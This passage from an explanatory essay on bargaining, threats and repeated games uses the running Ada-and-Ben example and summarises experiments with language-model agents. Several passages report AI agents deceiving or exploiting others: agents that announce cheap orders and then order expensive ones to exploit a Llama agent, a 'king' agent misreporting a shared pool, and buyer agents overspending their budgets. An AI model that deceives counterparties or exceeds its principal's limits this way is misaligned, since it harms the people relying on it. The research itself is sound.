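Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated sales of cars, electronics and property between older models. They compared cases where both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in their tests, with cases where one side used a weaker model. Weak sellers took in 9.5% less on average, and weak buyers paid about 2% more. The difference doesn't mean that buyers lose little from a weak agent. Two strong agents agreed on a discount of only 6.1% from the retail price, so buyers had little to lose, and the two weakest buying agents lost about half of it. (The average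 payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate these percentages.)

Zhu and colleagues found that a small Qwen model exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases. Buyer agents with larger budgets bargained less hard and often settled for worse deals, and some revealed their budget early and then paid more than the retail price. These results give Ben a reason not to tell his agent the most he could pay.

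In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, greater capability didn't reliably win a larger share of the surplus, but the split did depend on which company had made the model. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers took 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Some of this difference came from how the models talked, since the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when the agents could exchange only numbers.

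Patience had the strongest influence on the split, as theory predicts. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two agents who take turns making offers over a surplus that is worth less to them with each round of delay. If the first proposer has discount factor *δ*₁ and the other has *δ*₂, the first proposer should get a share of (1 − *δ*₂)/(1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂). With both factors at 0.9, that is 53%. If the other agent's factor falls to 0.8, it is 71%, because the other agent will accept less to avoid waiting. A user can set an artificial agent's patience in the prompt, regardless of how much the user actually loses by waiting. In Liang and Xu's experiment, though, agents took 2.98 rounds on average, where ideal play would have taken 1.25, and the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, so even an agent that can wait for a better share may lose by waiting.

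*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a negotiator also gains from knowing what its partner wants. Two copies of a Qwen model, one as buyer and one as seller, negotiated a car sale with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some conditions, an agent received a ranked summary of its partner's priorities. The payoffs below run from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for an agent's ideal one.

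| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling sellers what buyers wanted helped the buyers. Informed agents' written reasoning identified their partners' priorities early and mostly correctly, so the sellers had understood the information. But they tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model of car or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in exchange. The first price that anyone mentioned predicted the final price far better than did how much either side cared about price.

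The agents missed exchanges like the one that gave Ada and Ben 8 points each when they split the site from the timetable. Cosentino and colleagues tried requiring each agent to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Each proposal made sense alone, but the two sides' proposals didn't build on each other. Both agents could instead score several complete packages and compare scores, so that neither has to find the exchange through a series of offers. This would work only if they scored honestly.

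### Why averaging can waste expertise

Agents with different goals can compromise by dividing something they both value, but when they disagree about a fact, meeting in the middle can make the answer worse. Suppose Ada and Ben both estimate what a plan will cost, and their errors are independent and unbiased. Ada's typical error is $1,000 and Ben's is $3,000. The average of their estimates has a typical error of √(1,000² + 3,000²)/2, or about $1,580, so they would do better to use Ada's figure. Averaging improves on her figure only if Ben's typical error is less than √3, or about 1.7, times hers. If they know how accurate each of them is, they can do slightly better than Ada alone by giving her estimate nine times the weight of his, for a typical error of about $950.

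Blending their members' views hurt the performance of the language-model teams mentioned earlier. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that they fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when told who that member was, and that the problem grew worse in larger teams. The paper contrasts them with human teams, which make better use of their experts. It recommends that anyone building a language-model team compare it with its best member working alone, since the team also costs more to run.

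The same habit made the teams harder to mislead, which can be worth the lost accuracy. Suppose Ben suspects that Ada may have shifted her cost estimate by $6,000 to favour plan A. Averaging their estimates would halve the shift. Let *s* be the chance that she has shifted hers, and measure errors in thousands of dollars. The average squared error is then 1 + 36*s* if they use her figure alone and 2.5 + 9*s* if they average. By this measure, Ben should prefer the average once he thinks the chance is above one in 18, even though he knows that Ada is three times as accurate as he is.

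## Withholding resources or refusing to take part

Ben doesn't have to accept any of these compromises. He can keep his money, and Ada can refuse to do her share of the work. If a deal that suited both was possible, a refusal leaves them both worse off, so Ada needs to know why Ben is refusing before she answers him.

### Four reasons to refuse

Suppose Ada offers Ben the lottery that Nash's rule picks, worth 4.5 to her and 7.5 to him, and he says no. He could be doing any of four things.

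| What Ben is doing | What his refusal tells Ada | How she should answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving for a better offer | Someone else will give him more than 7.5 | Match the offer if the deal is still worth it to her, or let him go |
| Holding out for better terms | He would take 7.5 but thinks he can get more | Work out whether he would really walk away, and leave her offer open |
| Punishing a breach | He thinks she broke an earlier agreement | Make good his loss, or show that she was unable to keep the agreement |
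| Refusing on principle | He finds some part of the plan unacceptable | Ask which part, and change the plan instead of the price |

A few tests help to separate these reasons for refusing. If Ben would take the same deal from a stranger, he is probably punishing Ada. If he is leaving, he can usually show her the other offer. If he objects on principle to a supplier that mistreats its workers, he should accept a plan with a different supplier even if it pays him a little less, which he would have no reason to do if he were only holding out.

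Ben has most reason to disguise his motive when he is holding out for more, because "I have another offer" and "I can't do that in good conscience" both sound firmer than "I want more". If Ada mistakes a principled refusal for a tactic and waits for Ben to give in, she gets 1 instead of 4.5 in every round she waits, and he may never give in. But if she accepts every appeal to principle, he has a reason to make more of them.

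A punishment should end at some point, and how long Ben should keep it up depends on how often the two expect to meet.

### When a refusal is credible

Ben's refusal to fund plan A is credible only while plan A gives him less than the 4 he gets from no deal. Suppose a change to plan A raises his payoff from it to 5. He can still announce that he will fund only plan B, but if Ada ignores him, he has to choose between 5 from plan A and 4 from no deal, so he will fund plan A. In a single meeting without contracts, losing the credible threat helps him, since he ends up with 5 instead of the 4 he used to get.

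An empty threat can still work if Ada doesn't know it is empty. Say Ben can earmark his money, and Ada must either agree to plan B, which gives her 3, or insist on plan A. If she thinks his threat is real with probability *q*, insisting gives her an expected 9(1 − *q*) + 1*q*, or 9 − 8*q*. She should give way only if *q* is above 0.75. An agent with a reputation for never yielding can raise *q* that high even if its payoffs wouldn't justify carrying out the threat.

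### Choosing threats before bargaining

So far Ben's only threat has been to keep his money. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his bargaining theory to agents that can threaten to do something worse. Each agent first chooses a threat. They then bargain, and if they don't agree, both must carry out their threats. The agents therefore choose the no-deal outcome themselves, knowing how it will affect the agreement.

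Suppose Ben could lend his money to a rival of Ada's, in which case he would lose 1 point and she would lose 3. Ada could take some of Ben's customers, in which case she would lose 1 point and he would lose 2.

| What happens if the talks fail | No-deal payoffs (Ada, Ben) | Agreement under Nash's rule (Ada, Ben) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben keeps his money | 1, 4 | 4.5, 7.5 |
| Ben funds the rival | −2, 3 | 3.5, 8.5 |
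| Ben funds the rival and Ada takes his customers | −3, 1 | 4, 8 |

In this example, a threat helps the agent making it if carrying it out would hurt the partner more than that agent, and it moves the agreement by half the difference between the two harms. The last row also shows how threats escalate. Ada's threat wins back half of what Ben's took from her, so the agreement ends up close to where it started. But if the talks then fail, Ada is 4 points worse off than after a simple refusal, and Ben is 3 points worse off.

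As with promises, Ben's threat affects the agreement only if he must carry it out. Once the talks had failed, he would rather keep his money than spend a point on hurting Ada. He therefore has to commit himself beforehand, for example by signing a contract with the rival that takes effect unless he and Ada agree by Friday.

### When a better offer elsewhere matters

An offer from a third party works differently, because Ben can't accept it and go on bargaining with Ada. Suppose the talks are heading for a deal that gives him 7.5 when someone offers him 6 to leave. He can't use the 6 as his no-deal payoff, which would raise his share to 8.5 under Nash's rule, because Ada can see that he would be worse off if he left. She therefore doesn't need to give him anything extra.

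In models like Rubinstein's, where agents take turns making offers, an agent's outside option matters only if it is worth more than the agent would get by bargaining. Even then, the partner only has to match it.

| Outside offer to Ben | Ben's payoff if the offer counts as his no-deal payoff | Ben's payoff if he has to leave to take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 9 | 7.5 |
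| 8 | 9 | 8 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two predictions on people, and the one in the last column performed well compared with the conventional one. The earlier result, in which each extra point of Ada's no-deal payoff won her half a point, therefore holds only if she keeps receiving that payoff while the talks continue, as she would from work she can do alone, and not if the payoff comes from an offer she must leave the talks to accept.

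An outside option can still destroy a deal if one agent asks for too much before finding out whether the other will leave. *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Prouix and colleagues, 1995) studies a game in which two players move at the same time. One claims a share of a cake, and the other either makes a claim or opts out for a fixed payment. If the cake is worth 10, the payment is 4, and the second player expects the first to claim 7, the second opts out because staying would bring at most 3, and the first gets nothing. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models the same danger by letting each side choose how tough to be, where more toughness always means more risk of a breakdown. The side that dislikes risk more gets the smaller share.

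### Why rational agents refuse at a cost to both

If Ada and Ben both knew all the payoffs and could make binding commitments, they could reach the agreement in advance, without the refusal. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why rational agents sometimes can't do this, building on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 work on the causes of war.

One reason talks fail is private information. Suppose Ada can make one final offer, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that Ben has another use for his money worth 7 to him, rather than his usual 4. If she offers a lottery worth just over 7 to him, he will always accept, and she will keep almost 5. If she offers just over 4, she will keep almost 8 if he accepts and get 1 if he refuses. The lower offer is worth about 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 to her, so she makes it. The talks then fail three times in ten, although a split of 4.5 for her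 and 7.5 for him would have suited both. Ben can't prevent this by telling her that he has 7, because he would say the same if he had 4.

Agents may also be unable to commit. Suppose that working on the shared plan would teach Ada Ben's trade. From the next round on, she could earn 7 alone, and her competition would cut Ben's no-deal payoff to 1. Nash's rule would then pick plan A every time, leaving Ben with 3. If he cooperates, he gets 7.5 now and 3 in each later round. If he refuses from the start, he gets 4 in every round. If he weighs all rounds equally and expects four or more later rounds, he should refuse. Both would prefer a deal in which Ada promised to keep giving him 7.5, but once she was stronger, she would gain by breaking it.

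A similar problem arises when the agents can't divide what is at stake, because a lottery helps only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose Ada and Ben draw lots with a one-in-four chance of plan A, and Ben is supposed to set aside his money for the winning plan. If plan A wins, he prefers to keep the money, so the draw is worth 2.5 to Ada instead of 4.5, and 7.75 to Ben instead of 7.5, a joint loss of 1.75. He can fix this by giving the money to a third party before the draw.

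Commitment can cause refusals as well as prevent them. If Ada commits to accepting no less than 6 of 12 points and Ben commits to no less than 8, their demands total 14 and cannot both be met. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who repeatedly divide a surplus. In each round, a player can stay flexible or commit to a demand, which slightly reduces their payoff. If the demands clash, neither player gets anything that round. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached.

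In Pei's model, an agent might refuse a bad deal because it would become the starting point for the next one. Pei shows that this can make fights less common. If past deals set no precedent, the only demand worth committing to is the whole surplus, because a flexible partner gives in to any demand and a partner who has committed to more than its usual share clashes with every demand. Pei proves that when deals do set precedents, there is a stable pattern in which patient players with low commitment costs demand exactly half in almost every round. The proof doesn't show that players will find this pattern, and the model also allows wasteful ones.

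### Could more capable agents avoid this?

More capable agents might be better at removing the causes of costly refusals. A program could let its partner inspect a copy of it, which would reveal its payoffs and commitments. Two programs could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

Sometimes Ada can learn what Ben's other offer is worth just because he is able to prove it. If it is worth 7, he will show it to her, because she then has to beat it. If he shows her nothing, she can infer that it is worth only 4.

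He may hesitate if the proof would also expose a weakness, such as accounts that reveal how to win over his customers. He could then agree to share the proof only if Ada first commits to a particular agreement and to not using what she learns. Copies of the two agents could also inspect each other in private and report only what the agents need to reach a bargain. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, prove that under certain conditions, agents that can disclose and commit in this way can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

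The Center on Long-Term Risk raises several objections to relying on this:

- Making itself transparent takes an agent time and effort, and it may fall behind a rival that doesn't bother.
- AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they are able to redesign themselves or inspect one another.
- A complex agent's willingness to fight may have no short description. Its partner might have to run expensive simulations to find out, and would still have to verify that the agent had disclosed the truth.
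- Partial progress can make things worse. If threats become more credible but not perfectly so, agents may make more of them and carry out more of them.

I find the problem of clashing commitments harder to answer than any of these.

Greater openness doesn't remove the risk that agents commit to incompatible demands, because each may have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to. Agents can reduce the damage by agreeing on a fallback, such as tossing a coin to choose between the two demands. Some agents may also have little reason to avoid conflict. Training that rewards a system for outscoring its opponents, rather than for scoring well, gives it a reason to accept a loss if they lose more.

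### Leaving shared work for a better offer

Sullivan, Glass and colleagues (1999), in *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork*, built a simulation called SPIRE to study agents that abandon shared work when something better turns up. In their example, a student on a computer-support team has promised to upgrade an operating system, and then a friend offers the student a ticket to a Nobel laureate's lecture. Each simulated week, a scheduler gives the agents tasks. Some agents then receive outside offers that pay more on average than the tasks, but they must default on a task to accept one. A teammate takes over the task if anyone is free. The team shares the cost of each default equally, and the cost is higher if nobody can take over.

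*The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) compared two penalties for defaulting in teams of 60 agents. Under the first, agents with worse records got less valuable tasks. Under the second, the scheduler assigned tasks at random but cut part of each agent's pay according to its own record and, to a lesser extent, the team's. Under both penalties, old defaults counted for less each week.

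The pay cut generally led to fewer defaults and more income from the shared work. Agents could predict the cut from their own behaviour, whereas the effect of a lower ranking depended on what everyone else did. But individual agents tended to earn somewhat less in total, partly because the simulation discarded the deducted pay.

Penalizing agents with worse tasks can also backfire. In *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents* (Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus, 2000), agents that cared less about future income fell to the bottom of the rankings and got poor tasks. This made outside offers more tempting, so they defaulted even more. But agents that put a very high weight on future income turned down even excellent offers, and earned less than the others even in teams made up entirely of similar agents.

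In mixed teams, the less responsible agents usually earned more than their teammates, while the team's income from shared work fell. The exception came when outside offers were scarce, at 10% of the number of tasks. Agents with no concern for their own record as team members earned 0.935 on a standardized scale, while those with some concern earned 0.950. Grosz and colleagues found free-riding again at an offer rate of 30%, after tuning the responsible agents' settings to that rate, although the free riders' advantage was small. The exception had seemed to offer a way to avoid free-riding, but this tuning did not reproduce it.

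Free-riding was profitable because the defaulter kept the whole gain and shared the cost with the team. If a default costs a team of 60 agents 60 points, the defaulter loses only 1. In a team of two it would lose 30, so Ada and Ben should be less tempted to default. Making the defaulter bear the whole cost would practically end defaults, but Grosz and colleagues expect it would also cut individual incomes significantly, because agents would miss offers worth taking.

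### Do language models use their leverage?

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested whether language models bargain differently when they have better or worse alternatives. Four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Some prompts gave one side a strong position, such as a seller in no hurry with plenty of interested buyers, and others gave one side a weak position, such as a buyer with young children and no other house under consideration. The table shows median prices when the prompt also described the house and its neighbours.

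| Position | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |

Strong sellers should have got more than weak ones, and strong buyers should have paid less. Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers clearly fit this pattern. Two models settled on the same price in all four cases, and o4-mini's strong sellers got $8,700 less than its weak ones. In the original version of the task, which favoured neither side, people typically settled at $230,000, but Shah and colleagues had no human results for the versions that favoured one side.

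The prompts may partly explain the models' results, because they described the alternatives in words and left both price limits unchanged. A buyer who can get a similar house at about the same price gains little by leaving, so the rule about outside options predicts only a small effect. Time pressure should have mattered more, as patience did in Liang and Xu's experiment, where the prompts stated it as a number. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which isn't enough to establish that. Anyone relying on such an agent would be wise to give it a figure for its best alternative and tell it to compare every offer with that figure.

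### Teaching the partner to do without you

Even a refusal that works can lose an agent a lot. If Ben holds out for 8 instead of 7.5, he loses 3.5 points in the round he refuses, and he needs seven rounds at 8 to earn them back.

Ben's refusals also give Ada a reason to depend on him less. A publisher that relies on one printer may keep its own press ready, partly to get better terms. Suppose Ada could raise her no-deal payoff from 1 to 5 by spending 3 points a round to maintain an alternative. In rounds where she and Ben agree, Nash's rule would give her 6.5 instead of 4.5, a gain of 2, which is less than the 3 points she spends. In rounds where he refuses, she would get 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. She should therefore maintain the alternative if she expects him to refuse more than half the time.

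Ben would then get 5.5 instead of 7.5 even in the rounds where they agreed. The more capable Ada is, the less she probably loses by replacing him, and once she can make 8 alone, she no longer needs anything he could withhold. He can reduce this risk by refusing rarely and by telling her exactly what would make him contribute again.

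## When repeated dealings favour compromise

Under Nash's rule, Ada gets plan A one time in four and plan B the other three. In a single meeting, only a contract can hold her to plan B. If she and Ben keep meeting, he can hold her to it himself by threatening to withhold his money next time.

### How patient they have to be

Suppose Ada and Ben draw lots before each round, with a one-in-four chance of plan A. Ada then averages 4.5 points a round and Ben averages 7.5. If Ada ever runs plan A when the lot has picked plan B, Ben will never pay again.

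Breaking the deal gives Ada 9 instead of 3, a gain of 6. From the next round on she gets 1 instead of an average of 4.5, a loss of 3.5 a round. If her discount factor is *δ*, those losses are worth 3.5(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) today, which adds up to 3.5*δ*/(1 − *δ*). She does better by keeping the deal if this is at least 6, so she needs

*δ* ≥ 6/(6 + 3.5) ≈ 0.63.

If the discount factor reflects only the chance of meeting again, this means an average of 1.7 more rounds. With a fixed rotation instead of drawing lots, Ada is most tempted just after her own turn, when she has the longest wait for the next one, and she needs a discount factor of about 0.66.

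Ben is tempted to break the deal when the lot picks plan A, because he can keep his money and get 4 instead of 3. He would gain 1 in that round but lose 3.5 in every later round, so he needs a discount factor of only 1/4.5, or about 0.22, to keep the deal. Whether it lasts therefore depends more on Ada's patience than on his.

The table shows the same calculation if Ada becomes able to do better alone, assuming that they adjust the lottery to follow Nash's rule.

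| Ada's no-deal payoff | Her average under the deal | Her loss per round after a breach | Discount factor she needs | Discount factor Ben needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Ada's share of the deal grows, but she has less to lose by breaking it. With a no-deal payoff of 7 and a discount factor of 0.9, she would break the deal reached under Nash's rule. Ben could still get her to stick to a lottery with an 80% chance of plan A, but that would leave him with 4.2, barely more than he gets alone.

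### How long to withhold

Ben doesn't always have to withhold forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, Ada loses 3.5 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 5.985 points over two rounds of withholding, slightly less than the 6 she gained, so he needs three rounds. If her no-deal payoff is 5, he needs six. If it is 7, no number of rounds is enough, because she loses only 4.5 points even if he withholds permanently.

Ben also loses 3.5 points a round by withholding his money. After a breach, Ada can point out that they would both gain by starting again at once, and if she expects him to agree, the threat of withholding doesn't deter her. Ben could instead ask for six rounds of plan B in a row. Ada would lose about 6.3 points, slightly more than she gained from the breach, and Ben would get 9 a round instead of 4. She has reason to accept if he would otherwise keep his money for good.

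A shorter penalty is also safer when breaches can happen by accident. If an accidental breach happens in one round in 20, a rule of permanent withholding will end the deal after about 20 rounds, even if both agents meant to keep it.

### What the folk theorem promises

The *folk theorem* covers repeated games in general. Roughly, if agents are patient enough, any division that gives each of them more than it can secure alone can last, because each would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Ada can secure 1 and Ben 4, so the theorem covers a great many arrangements. With the original payoffs, these lotteries can last:

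| Discount factor of both agents | Chance of plan A | Ada's average | Ben's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | None can last | | |
| 0.5 | 67% | 7 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 33% to 72% | 5 to 7.3 | 7 to 4.7 |
| 0.75 | 0% to 78% | 3 to 7.7 | 9 to 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0% to 81% | 3 to 7.9 | 9 to 4.1 |

Moderately impatient agents have to compromise. At a discount factor of 0.6, choosing plan B every time would fail because Ada would have too little to lose, and the one-in-four lottery would fail too. Ben has to offer her plan A at least a third of the time, which gives him half a point less per round than Nash's rule but makes her reliable.

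The theorem doesn't predict that Ada and Ben will find any of these deals, because repetition also allows many worse arrangements. If Ben never pays and Ada would always run plan A, neither can gain by changing alone, however patient they are. They could also get stuck cooperating only every other round, which would average 2.75 for her and 5.75 for him.

### What can break the deal

| What helps | Why it helps | How it fails |
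| --- | --- | --- |
| Patience | Later losses count for more | An agent desperate for money now, or about to be replaced, stops caring about later rounds |
| No known last round | Ada always has something left to lose | Both learn when the dealings will end |
| Visible breaches | Ben can respond only to what he notices | Ada hides a breach |
| Stable power | Ada goes on needing Ben's money | She becomes able to do without him |
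| Small stakes in each round | One breach gains her little | One round is worth far more than the rest |

If both know that round 10 is the last, Ada will run plan A in that round whatever the lot picks, so Ben won't pay. Ada then loses nothing by ignoring the lot in round 9, so Ben won't pay in that round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

At a discount factor of 0.9, Ada's future losses from a breach are worth 31.5 points, so she would break the deal in a round with more than about five times the usual payoffs. Ben can make a breach less tempting by dividing the work into smaller parts. If their monthly discount factor is 0.5, the one-in-four deal fails with monthly payments. It holds with half-size payments twice a month, because the discount factor between payments rises to √0.5, or about 0.71. This assumes that Ada can run off with only half a month's money at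 a time.

### What people do in repeated games

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. Players knew the chance of another round with the same partner. The threshold for that chance has the same form as Ada's, which is the gain from betrayal divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round. Most people played many games, each with a new partner. The table shows how often they cooperated in the first round of a game.

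| Game | Chance of another round below the threshold | At or above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 7th | 13.9% | 48.8% |
| 15th | 16.7% | 53.1% |

People learned not to cooperate where theory rules it out, but only about half cooperated where theory allows it. With experience, they also responded more to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, a statistical model fitted to these data predicts that increasing that chance from 10.5% to 89.5% raises cooperation from 49% to 62% in the first game, and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

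People also cooperated less when they stood to lose more by trusting someone who betrayed them, although that loss doesn't appear in the threshold. Ben's risk here is small. At a discount factor of 0.9, the one-in-four deal is worth 35 points more to him than no deal if Ada keeps it. If she always runs plan A, he loses a point a round until the lot first picks plan B and he finds her out, for an average loss of about 1.3 points. He should therefore try the deal if he thinks she is at least 4% likely to keep it.

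Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared open-ended games with fixed-length games and found less opportunism in the open-ended ones. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe trust games in which experienced players trusted more and were more trustworthy when the game was open-ended. These games resemble Ben's decision to hand over money. A public goods experiment found no such difference in average contributions, though contributions fell more sharply as a known end approached.

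People can also learn to take turns. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes a game in which two players get nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose different options, one gets 3 and the other gets 2. In an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone, some pairs came close to perfect alternation, and turn-taking was much more common in a version played in real time.

### Unequal players

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied what happens when players differ in both resources and skill. In each round, two players received fixed shares of 100 tokens, and each chose how many to contribute to a common pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by that player's productivity and split the result equally. A player with a productivity of 1.6 who contributes one token gets back only 0.8, but the other player also gets 0.8.

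Full cooperation can last only if each player would lose at least as much from the other's future refusals as they save by refusing now. For two players, this means

*δr*ⱼ*e*ⱼ/2 ≥ (1 − *r*ᵢ/2)*e*ᵢ,

where *e* is a player's tokens per round, *r* is productivity, *i* is the player who is tempted and *j* is the partner. The discount factors below follow from this condition, and the contributions are the experimental results.

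| Tokens per round | Productivity | Discount factor needed | Share of tokens contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | None is enough | 45.5% |

The experiment had 436 participants. Each pair was due to play at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another after each round from the 20th on. Because the chance of continuing varied, the thresholds are only a guide to what the players faced, but contributions were lowest where the thresholds were highest.

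Inequality did no harm when the more productive player also had more tokens. Gains were largest in that case because more of the tokens earned the higher return. Cooperation suffered most in the last row, where the less productive player had most of the tokens. That player's contributions earned little, and the other player had too few tokens to effectively punish a refusal to contribute.

Players in the last row also seem to have had different ideas of fairness. The skilled player gave at least as large a share of their tokens as the richer player previously had in 85.9% of rounds, while the richer player matched the skilled player's previous share in only 44.9%. In 12.4% of cases both gave 25 tokens, which was all the skilled player had and a third of what the richer player had.

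Ada and Ben resemble this pair because she has the skill and he has the money, but his money gives him a lot of power over her. Inequality weakens a deal when it leaves one agent unable to make the other regret breaking it. Hauser and colleagues prove that cooperation is never possible in games of this kind if one player holds nearly everything.

### When one partner is a machine

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) credits Crandall and colleagues (2018) with showing that even ready-made messages from a machine roughly double mutual cooperation with people. Crandall's program based its messages on what it planned to do next, so its actions usually matched them. It also tended to keep cooperating once both players were doing so. Many human players didn't, and almost always earned less as a result.

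Anwar and Georgalos tested free conversation in an experiment with 234 people. Some played prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 and others played with another person. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another round. With the game's payoffs, cooperation can last if that chance is at least 35%.

| Partner | When they could chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 49% |
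| GPT-5.2 | Once, before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |

A single conversation was enough, probably because the model behaved predictably. It opened at least nine games out of ten by cooperating and rarely betrayed its partner first, so there was little lost cooperation for further conversation to restore. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with the model, although this gap was no longer clear in the last three games. People didn't show the tendency to exploit machines that Karpus and colleagues found in single games.

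When people could chat with their partner before every round, their most common strategy against a human was *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Against GPT-5.2, tit-for-tat disappeared and the most common strategy was to cooperate regardless of the partner's moves. Cooperation broke down so rarely that the two strategies can't be clearly distinguished in the data, but a less honest machine could easily exploit a person who really did cooperate regardless.

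Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out only about half of their threats to punish. If Ben is like them, Ada should give his threats less weight. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that he will withhold for good after a breach, she needs a discount factor of about 0.77 instead of 0.63 to keep the deal.

### Language models in repeated games

People respond strongly to whether they will meet a partner again, but many language models don't. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions, while Phi's cooperation rose from 28% to 50% when partners changed.

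Some models do change their behaviour when the game is more likely to end, though not always in the expected direction. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments in which the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10% to 25% and then to 75%. Google's Gemini became more ruthless as the chance rose and betrayed its partner every time at 75%, while OpenAI's model became more forgiving and cooperated every time at 75%. At that level, Ada would break the one-in-four deal if she were like Gemini and keep it if she were like OpenAI's model. Ben couldn't predict her choice from the payoffs alone, so he would need to know which kind of agent she was.

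The end of the game also affects how some models play. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that didn't know when a prisoner's dilemma would end cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time through round 15. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), trust between agents built up through mutual concessions and then collapsed near the end. In the same experiments, the agents cooperated when the difference in how much they valued the prize was small, and switched abruptly to selfish play when it was large.

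*CoopEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a Qwen model often defected in the first round of two repeated games. This is surprising for GPT-5.2, given how it treated people in the prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests that good conduct in one game is weak evidence of good conduct in another.

Conversation doesn't always help models agree. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), conversation improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but reduced it in a repeated game where the players wanted to make the same choice but disagreed about which one. That game is closer to Ada and Ben's problem, though the experimenters ran it fewer times than the prisoner's dilemma.

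Repeated dealings may also let other agents keep exploiting a weaker model. *When Agents Lie* (2026) put one Llama agent among four agents built on other models in a game where they shared a restaurant bill and announced their choices before ordering. When the others announced that they would order cheap meals, the Llama agent tended to order one, but the others then ordered expensive ones. The Llama agent averaged 0.82 points to the GPT agents' 2.37, and 0.02 to the Claude agents' 2.62. A Claude agent among GPT agents earned the same as they did. The effect depended on the game, so it doesn't show that weaker models always lose.

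Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested unequal power separately from unequal capability by using copies of one model for all the agents in each group. Four agents took money from a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to $120. Each agent earned a point for every $3 it took, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool.

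In some groups, one agent was a "boss", who chose after seeing what the others had taken. In others, one agent was a "king", who also chose this way but could take any amount. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool survived all 12 rounds, with five runs per cell.

| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king | With a king who could misreport the pool's size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
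| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

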